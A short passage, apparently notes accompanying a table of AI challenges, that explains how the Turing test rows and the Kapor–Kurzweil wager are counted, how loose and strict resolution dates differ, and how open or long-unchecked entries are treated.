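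The three rows for the Turing test are one challenge, so together they add one to N. The wager has its own row because Kapor and Kurzweil wrote new rules in 2002, and its waiting time starts then. A loose count uses the earliest resolution of each challenge, and a strict count uses the latest. A reading under which the challenge is still open ranks after any date. The month beside an open entry is when somebody last looked for a success. An entry that nobody has checked for three years should count as unknown until somebody checks it.
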